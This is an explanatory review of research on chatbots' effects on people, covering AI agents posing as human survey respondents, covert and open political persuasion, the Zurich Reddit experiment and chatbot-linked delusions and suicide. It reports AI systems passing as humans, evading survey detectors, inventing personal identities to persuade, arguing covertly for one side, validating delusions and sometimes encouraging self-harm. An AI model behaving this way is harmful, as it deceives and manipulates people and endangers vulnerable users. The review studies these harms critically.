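| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Failing any of five AI tests, Prolific | 6% |
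| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Failing any of five AI tests, Amazon's MTurk | 41% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* | Automated respondents, MTurk | 11–16% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* | Automated respondents, all other platforms | 1% or less |

The estimates differ mostly because each team counted different things. Someone who copies a question may only want to translate it, and someone who asks ChatGPT to write a paragraph may still answer the opinion slider honestly. The 6% failure rate on Prolific is also close to the false alarm rate, since 2.4% of the people tested in person failed too. With samples of about 200, that is 12 people compared with 5.

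The lowest figures come from a study in which Prolific had a stake. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the company funded the study, employs two of its authors and built its AI detector. The detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of 124 completed by humans, but that test covered only five agents. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the detector. Still, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues used their own tests and reached a similar conclusion, that Prolific has few AI respondents and MTurk has a serious problem. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

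Researchers can easily mistake human participants for bots. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) reported that the reaction times of several of their 39 Prolific participants looked machine-made. Another researcher later showed that their evidence could not establish that bots were responsible, and the team accepted this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman traces much apparent bot data to people in other countries who speak little English and fill in surveys for money.

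Panels have tightened their checks since Westwood's paper. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says the company verifies identities, runs more than 50 checks before people can join, and in February 2026 introduced software that monitors for non-human behaviour throughout a study. Researchers can also block pasting, record typing, or hide instructions in transparent text that only a machine will read. Rilla and colleagues warn that each of these measures may stop working as models improve.

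For now, some tests for detecting AI agents work better than Westwood expected. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues caught all but one of the agents that worked without human help, including agents that used an improved version of Westwood's instructions. The designer of the one they missed knew all their tests in advance, but that agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Such a cost is less of a deterrent in longer chatbot trials, some of which pay participants $100.

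### How fake respondents change a result

Random assignment spreads fake respondents roughly evenly between the groups, so their presence alone doesn't create a treatment effect. It depends on how they react to the treatment:

measured effect = (1 − f) × effect on real people + f × effect on fake respondents

Here f is the share of fake respondents. A simple bot that clicks at random doesn't react to the treatment, so it pulls the measured effect towards zero. A capable AI may instead infer what the researchers expect and answer accordingly.

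Westwood tested this by giving the AI one of the experiments that Mummolo and Peterson had repeated, which measured whether people are more willing to support a military strike on a country that is not a democracy. Real people's support was about 10 percentage points higher when the target was not a democracy. The AI's was about 34 points higher, and it usually guessed the hypothesis correctly when asked. In a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the AI exaggerated the effect by only 3 points.

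Suppose, then, that researchers measure opinions on a 0–100 scale and that fake respondents either ignore the treatment or shift by 30 points:

| Share of fakes | Real effect 10, fakes ignore the treatment | Real effect 0, fakes shift by 30 | Real effect 10, fakes shift by 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 12.0 | 18.0 |

When fakes make up 10% of the sample, the third column shows a 3-point effect where none exists. Larger samples make this false effect more likely to be statistically significant. If the standard deviation is 25 points, it would be significant about half the time with 500 people per group and about 97% of the time with 2,000 per group.

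Shrunken effects are probably the more common problem at present. The responses flagged in the Prolific study were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, like those of old-fashioned bots, whereas AI agents did better than people on nearly every measure. Detecting an effect that is 10% smaller takes about 23% more participants, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. The keystroke researchers got similar figures from simulations, in which effects were up to 10% smaller and the samples needed were up to 30% larger.

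The formula can also be used to estimate how much contamination would explain the persuasion results. If the real effect were zero and fake participants shifted by 30 points, they would have to make up 31% of the sample to produce the 9.4-point average effect in the British experiments. For a 2.5-point effect, like the one in the American election, 8% would be enough.

Secret use of AI is a bigger worry for experiments on learning, because they depend on a test that participants are supposed to take without AI. In the keystroke study, people who outsourced their answers scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest. If enough participants in both groups outsource their answers on the final test, any loss of skill will look smaller than it is.

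### Missing data and closed tools

Outsiders need the data to check any of this. Jason Collins (2025) writes in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that he has read hundreds of experiments on how people work with AI, and that fewer than 10% had openly available data. He also complains of small samples, "negligible pre-registration" and analyses flexible enough to give researchers several chances at a significant result. When he emailed authors for their data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day, but most never replied. The main conferences in the field encourage authors to share their materials but don't require it.

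Collins's figure is one reader's impression rather than an audit. He doesn't list the papers or say how he chose them, and he was mostly looking for ways to help people make better decisions with AI, not for studies of beliefs or loneliness. The figure is a good reason to check whether a paper's data are available, but we can't use it to estimate what share of the experiments on psychological effects would pass.

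The large persuasion studies are very different from the work he describes. They have thousands of participants, and referees of the election study could run its code. Preregistration has helped in other parts of the field too. For example, it let readers see that the analysis in the deactivation experiment had changed.

Missing materials are also a problem in the dispute over fake respondents. Rothschild and colleagues criticise Westwood for withholding his code. According to his paper, he posted the code that generates and analyses the answers, and withheld only the scripts that submit them to a survey website. But outsiders would need those scripts to test his AI respondent on a real panel, and would need Prolific's detector to check its low figures. Westwood and Prolific both have a reasonable excuse, since publishing either tool could help people cheat. One solution is to let a few independent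 researchers test such tools without making them public.

### The essay-writing study

The public heard about a study at the MIT Media Lab long before other researchers could check it. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools. Each group had 18 people, who kept the same method for three sessions. Eighteen of the 54 returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it. The sessions took place over four months.

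According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the participants were students from universities around Boston, who had 20 minutes to write on questions like those in American college entrance tests. They wore EEG caps, which recorded electrical activity in the brain, and the researchers used the recordings to estimate connectivity, or how closely the activity in different regions was linked. Connectivity was strongest in the group without tools and weakest in the ChatGPT group.

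The clearest result concerned quotation, not brain activity. Education Week (2025) reported that 83% of the ChatGPT group could not quote from their own essay, compared with 11% of each of the other groups. That is equivalent to 15 out of 18 people against 2 out of 18, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance. But people find it hard to quote sentences they didn't compose, so the result doesn't show that the ChatGPT group learned less about the topic or that using ChatGPT weakened their memory.

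The brain results are much less certain. With 18 people per group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.93 standard deviations. With nine per group, as in the last session, that minimum rises to about 1.3. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in a comment on the study that it needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also note that the researchers ran up to 1,000 tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how they corrected for running so many. Without correction, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 significant results even if no real differences existed.

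Some of the published results conflict with the idea that more help means less thinking. Stanković and colleagues point out that the ChatGPT group had stronger brain connectivity than the search group in some frequency bands, and that people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who used nothing. The original paper also reports in one place that people who switched away from ChatGPT quoted their last essay more accurately than people who switched to it, and reports the reverse in another.

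The "cognitive debt" in the study's subtitle is the idea that the effects of using ChatGPT persist after people stop. The evidence for this comes mainly from the fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity than people who had written without tools from the start. Everyone in that session rewrote an essay on a topic they had already covered, which may use the brain differently from starting a new one. Stanković and colleagues suggest that separating the effect of repeating a topic from any lasting effect of ChatGPT would have required groups that returned to a familiar topic with the same tool as before.

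Kosmyna and colleagues give many of these warnings themselves. On the study's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they call the conclusions preliminary and say they had few participants, all from one area, and tested only one chatbot and one kind of task. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity isn't necessarily good, because it can also mean someone is thinking inefficiently or is overwhelmed. That caution is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which treats weaker connectivity as evidence that ChatGPT users "underperformed". Chow reported in *TIME* that Kosmyna released the study before peer review because she thought its concerns were urgent.

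Later papers have left out the original study's cautions and sometimes misreported its facts. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) calls it a "large-scale EEG study". *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) describes a programming task that the study did not include and incorrectly says that every participant tried all three methods.

No other team appears to have published a direct replication. The protocol *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* describes a related trial that randomly assigns students to write with or without ChatGPT and tracks their eye movements and pupil size. The trial could test whether people put in less effort while using ChatGPT, but not whether any effect lasts for months. The school maths trial by Bastani and colleagues was much larger and ended with an exam, so it is far better evidence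 for the claim that practising with AI can leave people worse at working without it.

### A retracted review of ChatGPT and learning

Weak evidence has also made ChatGPT look more helpful for learning than researchers have shown it to be. In May 2025, a Springer Nature journal published a meta-analysis of 51 studies of students who did or did not use ChatGPT. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that the meta-analysis found "large positive" effects on performance. It also suggested that governments could promote ChatGPT in universities and secondary schools, according to Government Technology. Springer Nature retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, citing "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" without saying what they were. By then, hundreds of papers had cited it.

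In the National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Ben Williamson describes how Alyssa Lawson and colleagues re-examined the studies behind this meta-analysis and a similar one. They found that most had not given the comparison group equivalent teaching, so any advantage, even in an exact replication, could have come from the lessons rather than from ChatGPT.

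František Bartoš and his colleagues examined almost 70 meta-analyses of AI and learning. Most had reported benefits, but the team found severe publication bias and results that varied enormously between studies. They still think it plausible that AI helps people learn, but don't think the existing evidence justifies specific recommendations to schools or governments.

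## How much of a laboratory effect remains in ordinary life?

An experiment with genuine participants, a fair comparison and open data can still measure only how a chatbot affects people who are paid to talk to it. Outside the study, most people never start the conversation. Researchers have examined this problem mainly for political persuasion, but it applies equally to therapy apps that people stop using.

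Participants in an experiment can't easily avoid the argument. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the median participant typed 68 words and the chatbot more than 600, which is a lot to read for anyone who is free to close the window. No rival campaign replies during the chat, and the researchers ask for an opinion as soon as it ends, whereas voters hear from both sides for weeks before they decide. Differences in setting and content also explained part of the gap between the effects of academic and government nudges.

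### Four numbers multiplied together

The effect on a whole population is roughly

population effect = share reached × share who engage × effect among them × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign invites every voter to chat with a bot that raises support for its candidate by 10 percentage points among those who use it. If 1% accept and a third of the effect remains on election day, the campaign gains about 0.03 points, or about 330 votes per million voters. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that political advertisements move viewers' intended votes by an average of 0.7 points. If half the electorate sees an advertisement with that effect and a third of the effect remains, the campaign gains about 0.12 points, or about 1,170 votes per million voters.

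| | Reached | Engage | Effect among them | Share that lasts | Population effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 100% | 1% | 10 points | One third | 0.03 points |
| Advertisement | 50% | 100% | 0.7 points | One third | 0.12 points |

The advertisement is far weaker per person but gains more than three times as many votes. This comparison favors the advertisement, because its 0.7-point effect also comes from people who had to watch. If fewer than about three in ten viewers paid attention at home, the chatbot would gain more votes. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the 0.7-point effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

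*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's total effect depends more on how many people see it than on how persuasive it is, because popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* accepts this, although its own result concerns persuasiveness. It adds that the net effect also depends on what other persuasion a chat with an AI replaces.

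The four terms also depend on one another. For example, people who accept an invitation from a campaign's chatbot may already support the campaign, in which case the chatbot will affect them less than it affects randomly chosen participants.

### What does it cost to persuade a voter?

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured both persuasion and willingness to engage. In one of its two survey experiments, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained a month later.

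The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms to get members of the public to talk to a chatbot, at first offering nothing and later $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, 102 sent the chatbot at least one message and 73 sent at least two, so the invented 1% above is about right. The researchers calculated the cost per persuaded voter by dividing the cost of a conversation by the 5-point lasting effect.

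| Where the people came from | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, unpaid | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta, paid $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

For comparison, the researchers estimated that a campaign video costs $100 per persuaded voter, but this figure rests on a very uncertain assumption. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used 1%, which cut the video's lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05, but kept all 5 points for the chatbot.

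Other assumptions reverse the ranking:

| Share of survey effect kept, video | Share kept, chatbot | Cost per voter, video | Cost per voter, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% | 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $340–530 |

(The top row is the researchers' own estimate, and the others apply their method to different shares.)

If the chatbot keeps its full effect, the video is cheaper than the chatbot once it keeps more than about 2% of its own effect. The researchers chose 1% for the video because real campaigns usually persuade very few people and experts tend to be overconfident, but those reasons apply to chatbots too. Judging from the transcripts, people on Prolific seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people on Meta. The researchers also counted a conversation on Meta after a single message, while the median survey participant took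 four turns. They acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect.

A "persuaded voter" here means someone who supports a tuition policy a month later, and nobody measured how people voted. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) adds that participants may have thought the chatbot was neutral because they used it in a scientific study.

The estimates of scale are more convincing than the estimates of cost. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so a campaign that reached all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. Showing the Meta advertisement to half of American adults would gain about 57,000. The researchers concluded that chatbots did not yet threaten democracy much more than existing campaign methods.

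In their 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues found a larger effect with newer models, about 20 points on the same tuition policy. That raises one term in the formula by about half, so a persuaded voter would cost about a third less if everything else stayed the same. But they did not measure whether anyone would choose to talk to these models or how long the effect lasted. A campaign would gain more from persuading two people in a hundred to start a conversation, rather than one, than from switching to the newer models.

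CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes midterm campaigns that used AI to exchange text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them. Voters receive these texts without having to look for a chatbot, which could raise both reach and engagement. If a campaign chose at random which voters to text, it could measure the overall effect without estimating reach and engagement separately.

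### An assistant that argued for eight weeks

A company that runs a popular chatbot could slip arguments into its users' existing conversations without having to recruit anyone. Velez and colleagues tested this in their eight-week experiment. It is probably the nearest thing to a field trial from the 2026 midterm campaign, although its topic, universal basic income, was not an election issue. They built an assistant with web search and a voice mode, and 3,160 registered voters used it for four weeks before the covert arguments began.

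The covert arguments moved support for a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one open conversation. The interval around the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift could be zero or large enough to decide a close vote.

The researchers emphasise that the assistant rarely had a chance to argue. They had expected nearly everyone to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60%. Even so, the topic came up in only 3.4% of the treatment group's conversations.

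The researchers emphasize how rarely the covert arguments came up, but this explains only part of the roughly tenfold gap between covert and open persuasion on the full opinion scale. Being in the covert group made people 51 percentage points more likely to encounter an argument for the assigned side at least once. Dividing the average covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives about 0.07 for the people the arguments reached, a fifth of the 0.36 for an open conversation. Limited exposure therefore halved the effect. The remaining fivefold difference is probably because people got only a sentence or two in a chat about something else, often weeks before the final survey.

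There is some evidence that the effect fades. The effect on those reached was 0.14 among people who'd had a conversation suited to the topic in the day before the survey, and 0.09 among those who'd had one in the week before. But the researchers didn't randomise when people discussed the economy, so these groups may differ in other ways.

The experiment was still more favourable to persuasion than ordinary life. Participants earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations. The team emailed 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423, so participants were also unusually willing to take part.

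Openly political conversations are rare too. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for the last week of September 2026. Elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01%. These are shares of conversations, but the formula uses shares of people. If election chats were spread evenly, about a third of people who held ten conversations a week would have at least one over eight weeks. Politically engaged people probably have most of these chats, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

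### The Reddit experiment

On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how University of Zurich researchers secretly tested AI-written replies there between November 2024 and March 2025. AI models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model chose the best, and an account that looked human posted it after a random delay. For some replies, the system also guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

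In a draft paper, the Zurich team claimed that the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human comments. The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The protests that followed stopped the paper's publication, though people often say the experiment itself was halted. Forum users had not consented to an experiment or to the profiling, and some accounts used invented professions and personal traumas. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the draft was taken down, and the principal investigator received a formal warning.

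The experiment was closer to ordinary life than a survey in that posters weren't paid to read the replies and could compare them with replies from other people. But they had come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, so nearly all of them would engage, unlike voters in general. Posters also award deltas publicly and soon after reading a reply, and a delta doesn't show what they believe a month later.

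The claim that the AI was more persuasive than humans is even weaker. The researchers compared three versions of the AI but didn't randomly assign any human writers, so the human figure came from whoever happened to reply. Casual remarks count as failed attempts at persuasion in that figure, while the AI posted only the best of 16 drafts. Other researchers can't properly check the result because no paper has been published.

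Reddit let the moderators release the AI comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed all 1,532 of them. The AI claimed an identity, such as immigrant or medical worker, in 43% of the comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%. Its comments were more adversarial than human arguments on the forum and cited outside sources more often.

If the comments did persuade people, the invented life stories may have been part of the reason, and ChatGPT can't easily use such stories when people know they are talking to an AI. The analysis can't establish whether the stories helped, because the archive doesn't show which model or version of the experiment produced each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed didn't test which tactics won deltas.

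### Chatbots that only inform

Some researchers have built chatbots to help voters rather than persuade them. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 Californians in October 2024 and randomly gave each of them either the state's official voter guide or a chatbot that answered questions from the same guide. Each person then took a quiz on one of three ballot measures, with the guide or chatbot on the screen.

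When answers were deep in the guide, the guide group got 76% of questions right, and the chatbot group scored 13.7 percentage points higher. The groups did equally well on basic questions. They also scored the same a week later, when everyone took a similar quiz without help. The chatbot had apparently made it easier to look up answers without helping people remember them.

The researchers found no clear effect on whether or how people said they voted. This is weak evidence of no effect, since 38% of participants didn't answer the post-election survey and the estimates for vote direction were imprecise. A chatbot that presents both sides could also change many individual decisions without moving votes toward either side on average.

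BallotBot also measured whether people kept using the tool by choice, which few experiments do. Participants could use their guide or chatbot for another week, and the researchers sent everyone a reminder with a link. Only about 14% of the chatbot group used it again, a similar share to the guide group, even though they lived in California, had an election coming up and had already learned how to use the tool.

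Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto led similar work on a voting-advice chatbot, which discusses a user's priorities and explains where the parties stand. Macdonald (2026) reports three experiments with nearly 2,900 American voters under 35 who had no party. They gained about 13 percentage points in knowledge of party positions on the issues they cared about and about 4 points on other issues, but the chatbot had little effect on party preference or voting intention. Sevi suggests that polarisation in the United States may have put them off joining a party, and plans to try the chatbot in Canadian high schools.

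*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), a study of 2,474 voters in California and Texas, found that people who used a different chatbot said they were more likely to vote. This doesn't contradict the BallotBot result, because many people who say they intend to vote don't, and someone who has just used a helpful voter guide may feel they ought to say they will. American voter files record who voted, so researchers could check whether the participants did.

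The best way to measure how much of an effect carries over is to test the same tool in both settings at once. *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* describes such a design from the 2024 British election, with a survey experiment running alongside a field experiment inside a real voting-advice website. Nobody seems to have done the same with a persuasive chatbot.

### Could laboratory studies understate influence?

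The evidence so far suggests that laboratory effects shrink in ordinary life. But survey experiments leave out features of real chatbot use that could strengthen chatbots' influence.

People talk to chatbots for months, so small effects might add up. In the weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues, the covert effect showed no sign of growing. But people in the covert group averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income, so the experiment hardly tested repeated persuasion. A proper test would randomly assign people to one open conversation or to eight, and follow both groups for months. If the extra conversations added 0.05 standard deviations, a simple comparison would need about 6,300 people per group to detect it. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that the effect of a short partisan article or video could last up to a week, but concluded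 that detecting a build-up from several would take an unrealistic number of people.

People may also trust a familiar assistant more than a chatbot they meet in a survey. In the same field experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who already trusted the assistant and 0.021 among the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain. The open conversation took place with a separate chatbot inside the survey, so nobody has compared the same open argument from a familiar assistant and an unfamiliar one. Researchers could do this by having half the participants talk to the assistant they've used for months. This would be much easier with an AI company's help, because companies own the assistants people know best.

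A participant in a persuasion study usually has an opinion already and hasn't asked for advice, whereas a voter with a half-completed ballot may want someone to tell them what to choose. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some voters asked chatbots for this help in the midterms, and *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots were recommending candidates. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai) describes a poll in which 21% of voters under 35 planned to get election information from chatbots, compared with 8% of those over 65. Close to 100% of voters who ask a chatbot for advice will engage with its answer, and in an obscure local race they may have little other information to weigh against it.

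To test whether AI advice affects real votes, researchers could recruit people who already plan to ask an AI about their ballot and randomly assign them an AI that either recommends candidates or only lists their positions. Because ballots are secret, researchers would have to ask people how they voted. The experiment raises an ethical problem because it could change the result of a small election. Researchers could use mock ballots instead, but people would have less reason to care about the AI's answer.

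The hardest effect to test is a very small one spread across a popular model's many users. McQue reports that about half of American adults use chatbots. If a slant in a popular model moved all of those users by 0.23 percentage points, and the effect lasted, it would match the advertisement in the example above. A simple experiment would need more than 700,000 people per group to detect a shift that small. The slant would also be the same in every copy of the model, so its effects wouldn't partly cancel out as those of human canvassers with different opinions do.

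So far there is little sign that chatbots shift opinions much unless they are instructed to. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, people became clearly more likely to agree with models that were instructed to argue for a side. Liberal-leaning models without such instructions had no detectable effect, with an odds ratio of 0.99 and an interval from 0.82 to 1.19. On an evenly divided question, the top of that interval is still a shift of about 4 percentage points, far more than the 0.23 in the example.

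Only AI companies have enough users to measure such small effects directly. When they introduce a new model, they could give it to randomly chosen users first, then survey both those users and the ones still using the old model about their opinions. Outsiders, as Velez and colleagues point out, can regularly send chatbots the same questions and look for changes in the answers. This would reveal a new slant in what a chatbot tells people, but not whether it had changed anyone's mind.

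## Can experiments detect rare and severe harm?

Public alarm about chatbots mostly concerns delusions, self-harm and suicide, which ordinary experiments are poorly suited to detecting. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts before she took her own life. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on a paper that linked extensive chatbot use to psychological harm and suicide. But most trials recruit fairly healthy volunteers, let them use a chatbot for between ten minutes and a month, and compare the groups' average scores.

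### How large would a trial have to be?

If 1,000 people use a chatbot in a trial and none has a psychotic episode, in which a person loses touch with reality, the trial still can't rule out a risk of 3 in 1,000. When each person's risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The month-long French loneliness trial had about 6,200 people in the group that used AI. Even if none of them had a psychotic episode, the risk over the month could have been as high as 5 in 10,000. If a billion users faced that risk, about half a million of them would have an episode within a month.

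Some people also have a first psychotic episode without ever using a chatbot, so researchers need a comparison group. For rare events, the number of people each group needs for 80% power is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with the chatbot, and 7.84 is the square of the 2.8 in the earlier formula for the minimum detectable effect.

| Risk per 10,000 people, without and with the chatbot | People needed per group | Extra cases among a billion users |
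|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.1 | 16.5 million | 10,000 |
| 1 and 2 | 235,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 and 5 | 29,000 | 400,000 |
| 1 and 10 | 11,000 | 900,000 |

In an experiment with two groups of 235,000 people, a doubled risk would produce only about 47 cases in one group and 24 in the other. The British persuasion experiments, with 76,977 people in all, would have been far too small to detect such an increase.

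Trials can also be too short to detect severe harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) argues that people drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, with no single tipping point. A trial with one short conversation would miss this gradual change, however many people took part.

### When the average is zero

An average can also hide severe harm that is fairly common. Suppose a chatbot lowers the PHQ-9 depression scores of 99% of users by 0.1 points and raises the scores of the other 1% by 9.9 points. The average change is zero, but a user in the harmed 1% who started with a score of about 3 would now score about 13, well past the threshold for moderate depression. If the chatbot harmed only 1 user in 10,000 this badly and had no effect on the others, the average would rise by about 0.001 points, which no trial could detect.

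Researchers can look for rare, severe harm by reporting how many people in each group got much worse. If 0.5% of people normally worsen by ten points during a trial and the chatbot raises that share to 1.5%, about 1,550 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. A trial as large as the French one could detect this, but only if the people who got much worse answered the final survey. Someone in a psychiatric ward probably won't answer it, so the people with the worst outcomes may be among the dropouts.

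### Case reports and chat logs

Doctors often first notice a new danger in individual patients. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who developed delusions while using a chatbot. López González appears to describe the same patient in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The patient had been sleeping badly and hoped the chatbot could digitally resurrect her brother, who had died three years earlier.

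Other cases have even more competing explanations. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with chatbots over three months. Some of the replies suggested she had supernatural powers, but she also arrived at hospital with a fever, after a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors rather than the primary cause.

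Because the messages survive, a case report can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but it can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Without ChatGPT, the woman in Chatterjee's article might have talked to somebody who could have helped her, or she might have told nobody.

In Harvard University's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous describes four roles that he and his colleagues think a chatbot can play in psychosis. As a catalyst, it triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it. As an amplifier, it worsens existing symptoms. It can also be a co-author, which develops a dangerous story with the user, or the object of a delusion. Torous thinks catalysts are very rare and hard to identify, partly because the people involved have often stayed up all night and isolated themselves, which can bring on psychosis in someone genetically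 predisposed to it.

Larger collections of cases have the same weakness. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports that users or their relatives and friends had sent to a support group. They judged that 102 described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. The reports can't provide a rate of harm, because the group had asked only for accounts of harm and nobody knows how large a population of users they came from. Morrin and colleagues call their work "preliminary signal detection".

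They also found that most of the harm began between April and September 2025, and they note that OpenAI admitted in April that an update had made its GPT-4o model too sycophantic. The timing suggests a possible link, but only 86 reports gave a date. The support group also began collecting reports in August 2025, and people were most likely to remember and report recent harm.

Chat logs show more of what happened. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used an AI to label 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. The researchers found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help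 in 56% of their replies to these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

These replies are serious failures whether or not they changed what anyone did. But Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of heavy users without delusions, so they can't tell which features of the conversations are dangerous. They found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages (they also give a figure of more than 80%), but one of the signs they counted was summarising what the user had said, which chatbots also do in many harmless conversations. Conversations lasted about twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but people who are already attached to a chatbot may both write such messages and keep talking.

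*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's paranoia. The user expresses a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user returns with a stronger version, which the chatbot draws on in its next reply. The Oxford-led team simulated this 300 times, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing a user with some degree of paranoia and another playing the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. The simulation supports the idea that a model can adapt to paranoia in a harmful way, but as the researchers acknowledge, it provides little evidence about how people think, because no people took part.

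### Shares without a baseline

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The two groups overlap. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) converts these shares into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users.

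These figures have a denominator, which the case collections lack, but they count signs in conversations and not harm from ChatGPT. Some of the signs are also false alarms, as OpenAI explains in a footnote. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 really is psychotic or manic in a given week, and that the detection system catches 90% of them but also flags 0.06% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 90 people correctly and 600 wrongly. The total is 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's figure, but 87% of the people flagged would be false alarms. (These rates are invented, and a system that misses many real cases could make the published share too low instead.)

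OpenAI also provides no baseline from people who don't use ChatGPT. If 3 in 10,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would be 240,000 people a year among 800 million users, or about 4,600 a week. Many would presumably tell ChatGPT about their delusions, and some would get replies that agreed with those delusions. Journalists could therefore find hundreds of genuine and disturbing cases even if chatbots had caused none of them.

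Hospital records come closer to a proper count. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of psychiatric patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients, which is 0.07% of the roughly 54,000 treated but 30% of the 126 whose notes mentioned chatbots. The rate of harm among chatbot users can't be calculated because staff did not routinely ask patients whether they used chatbots. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots in ways that could help their mental health.

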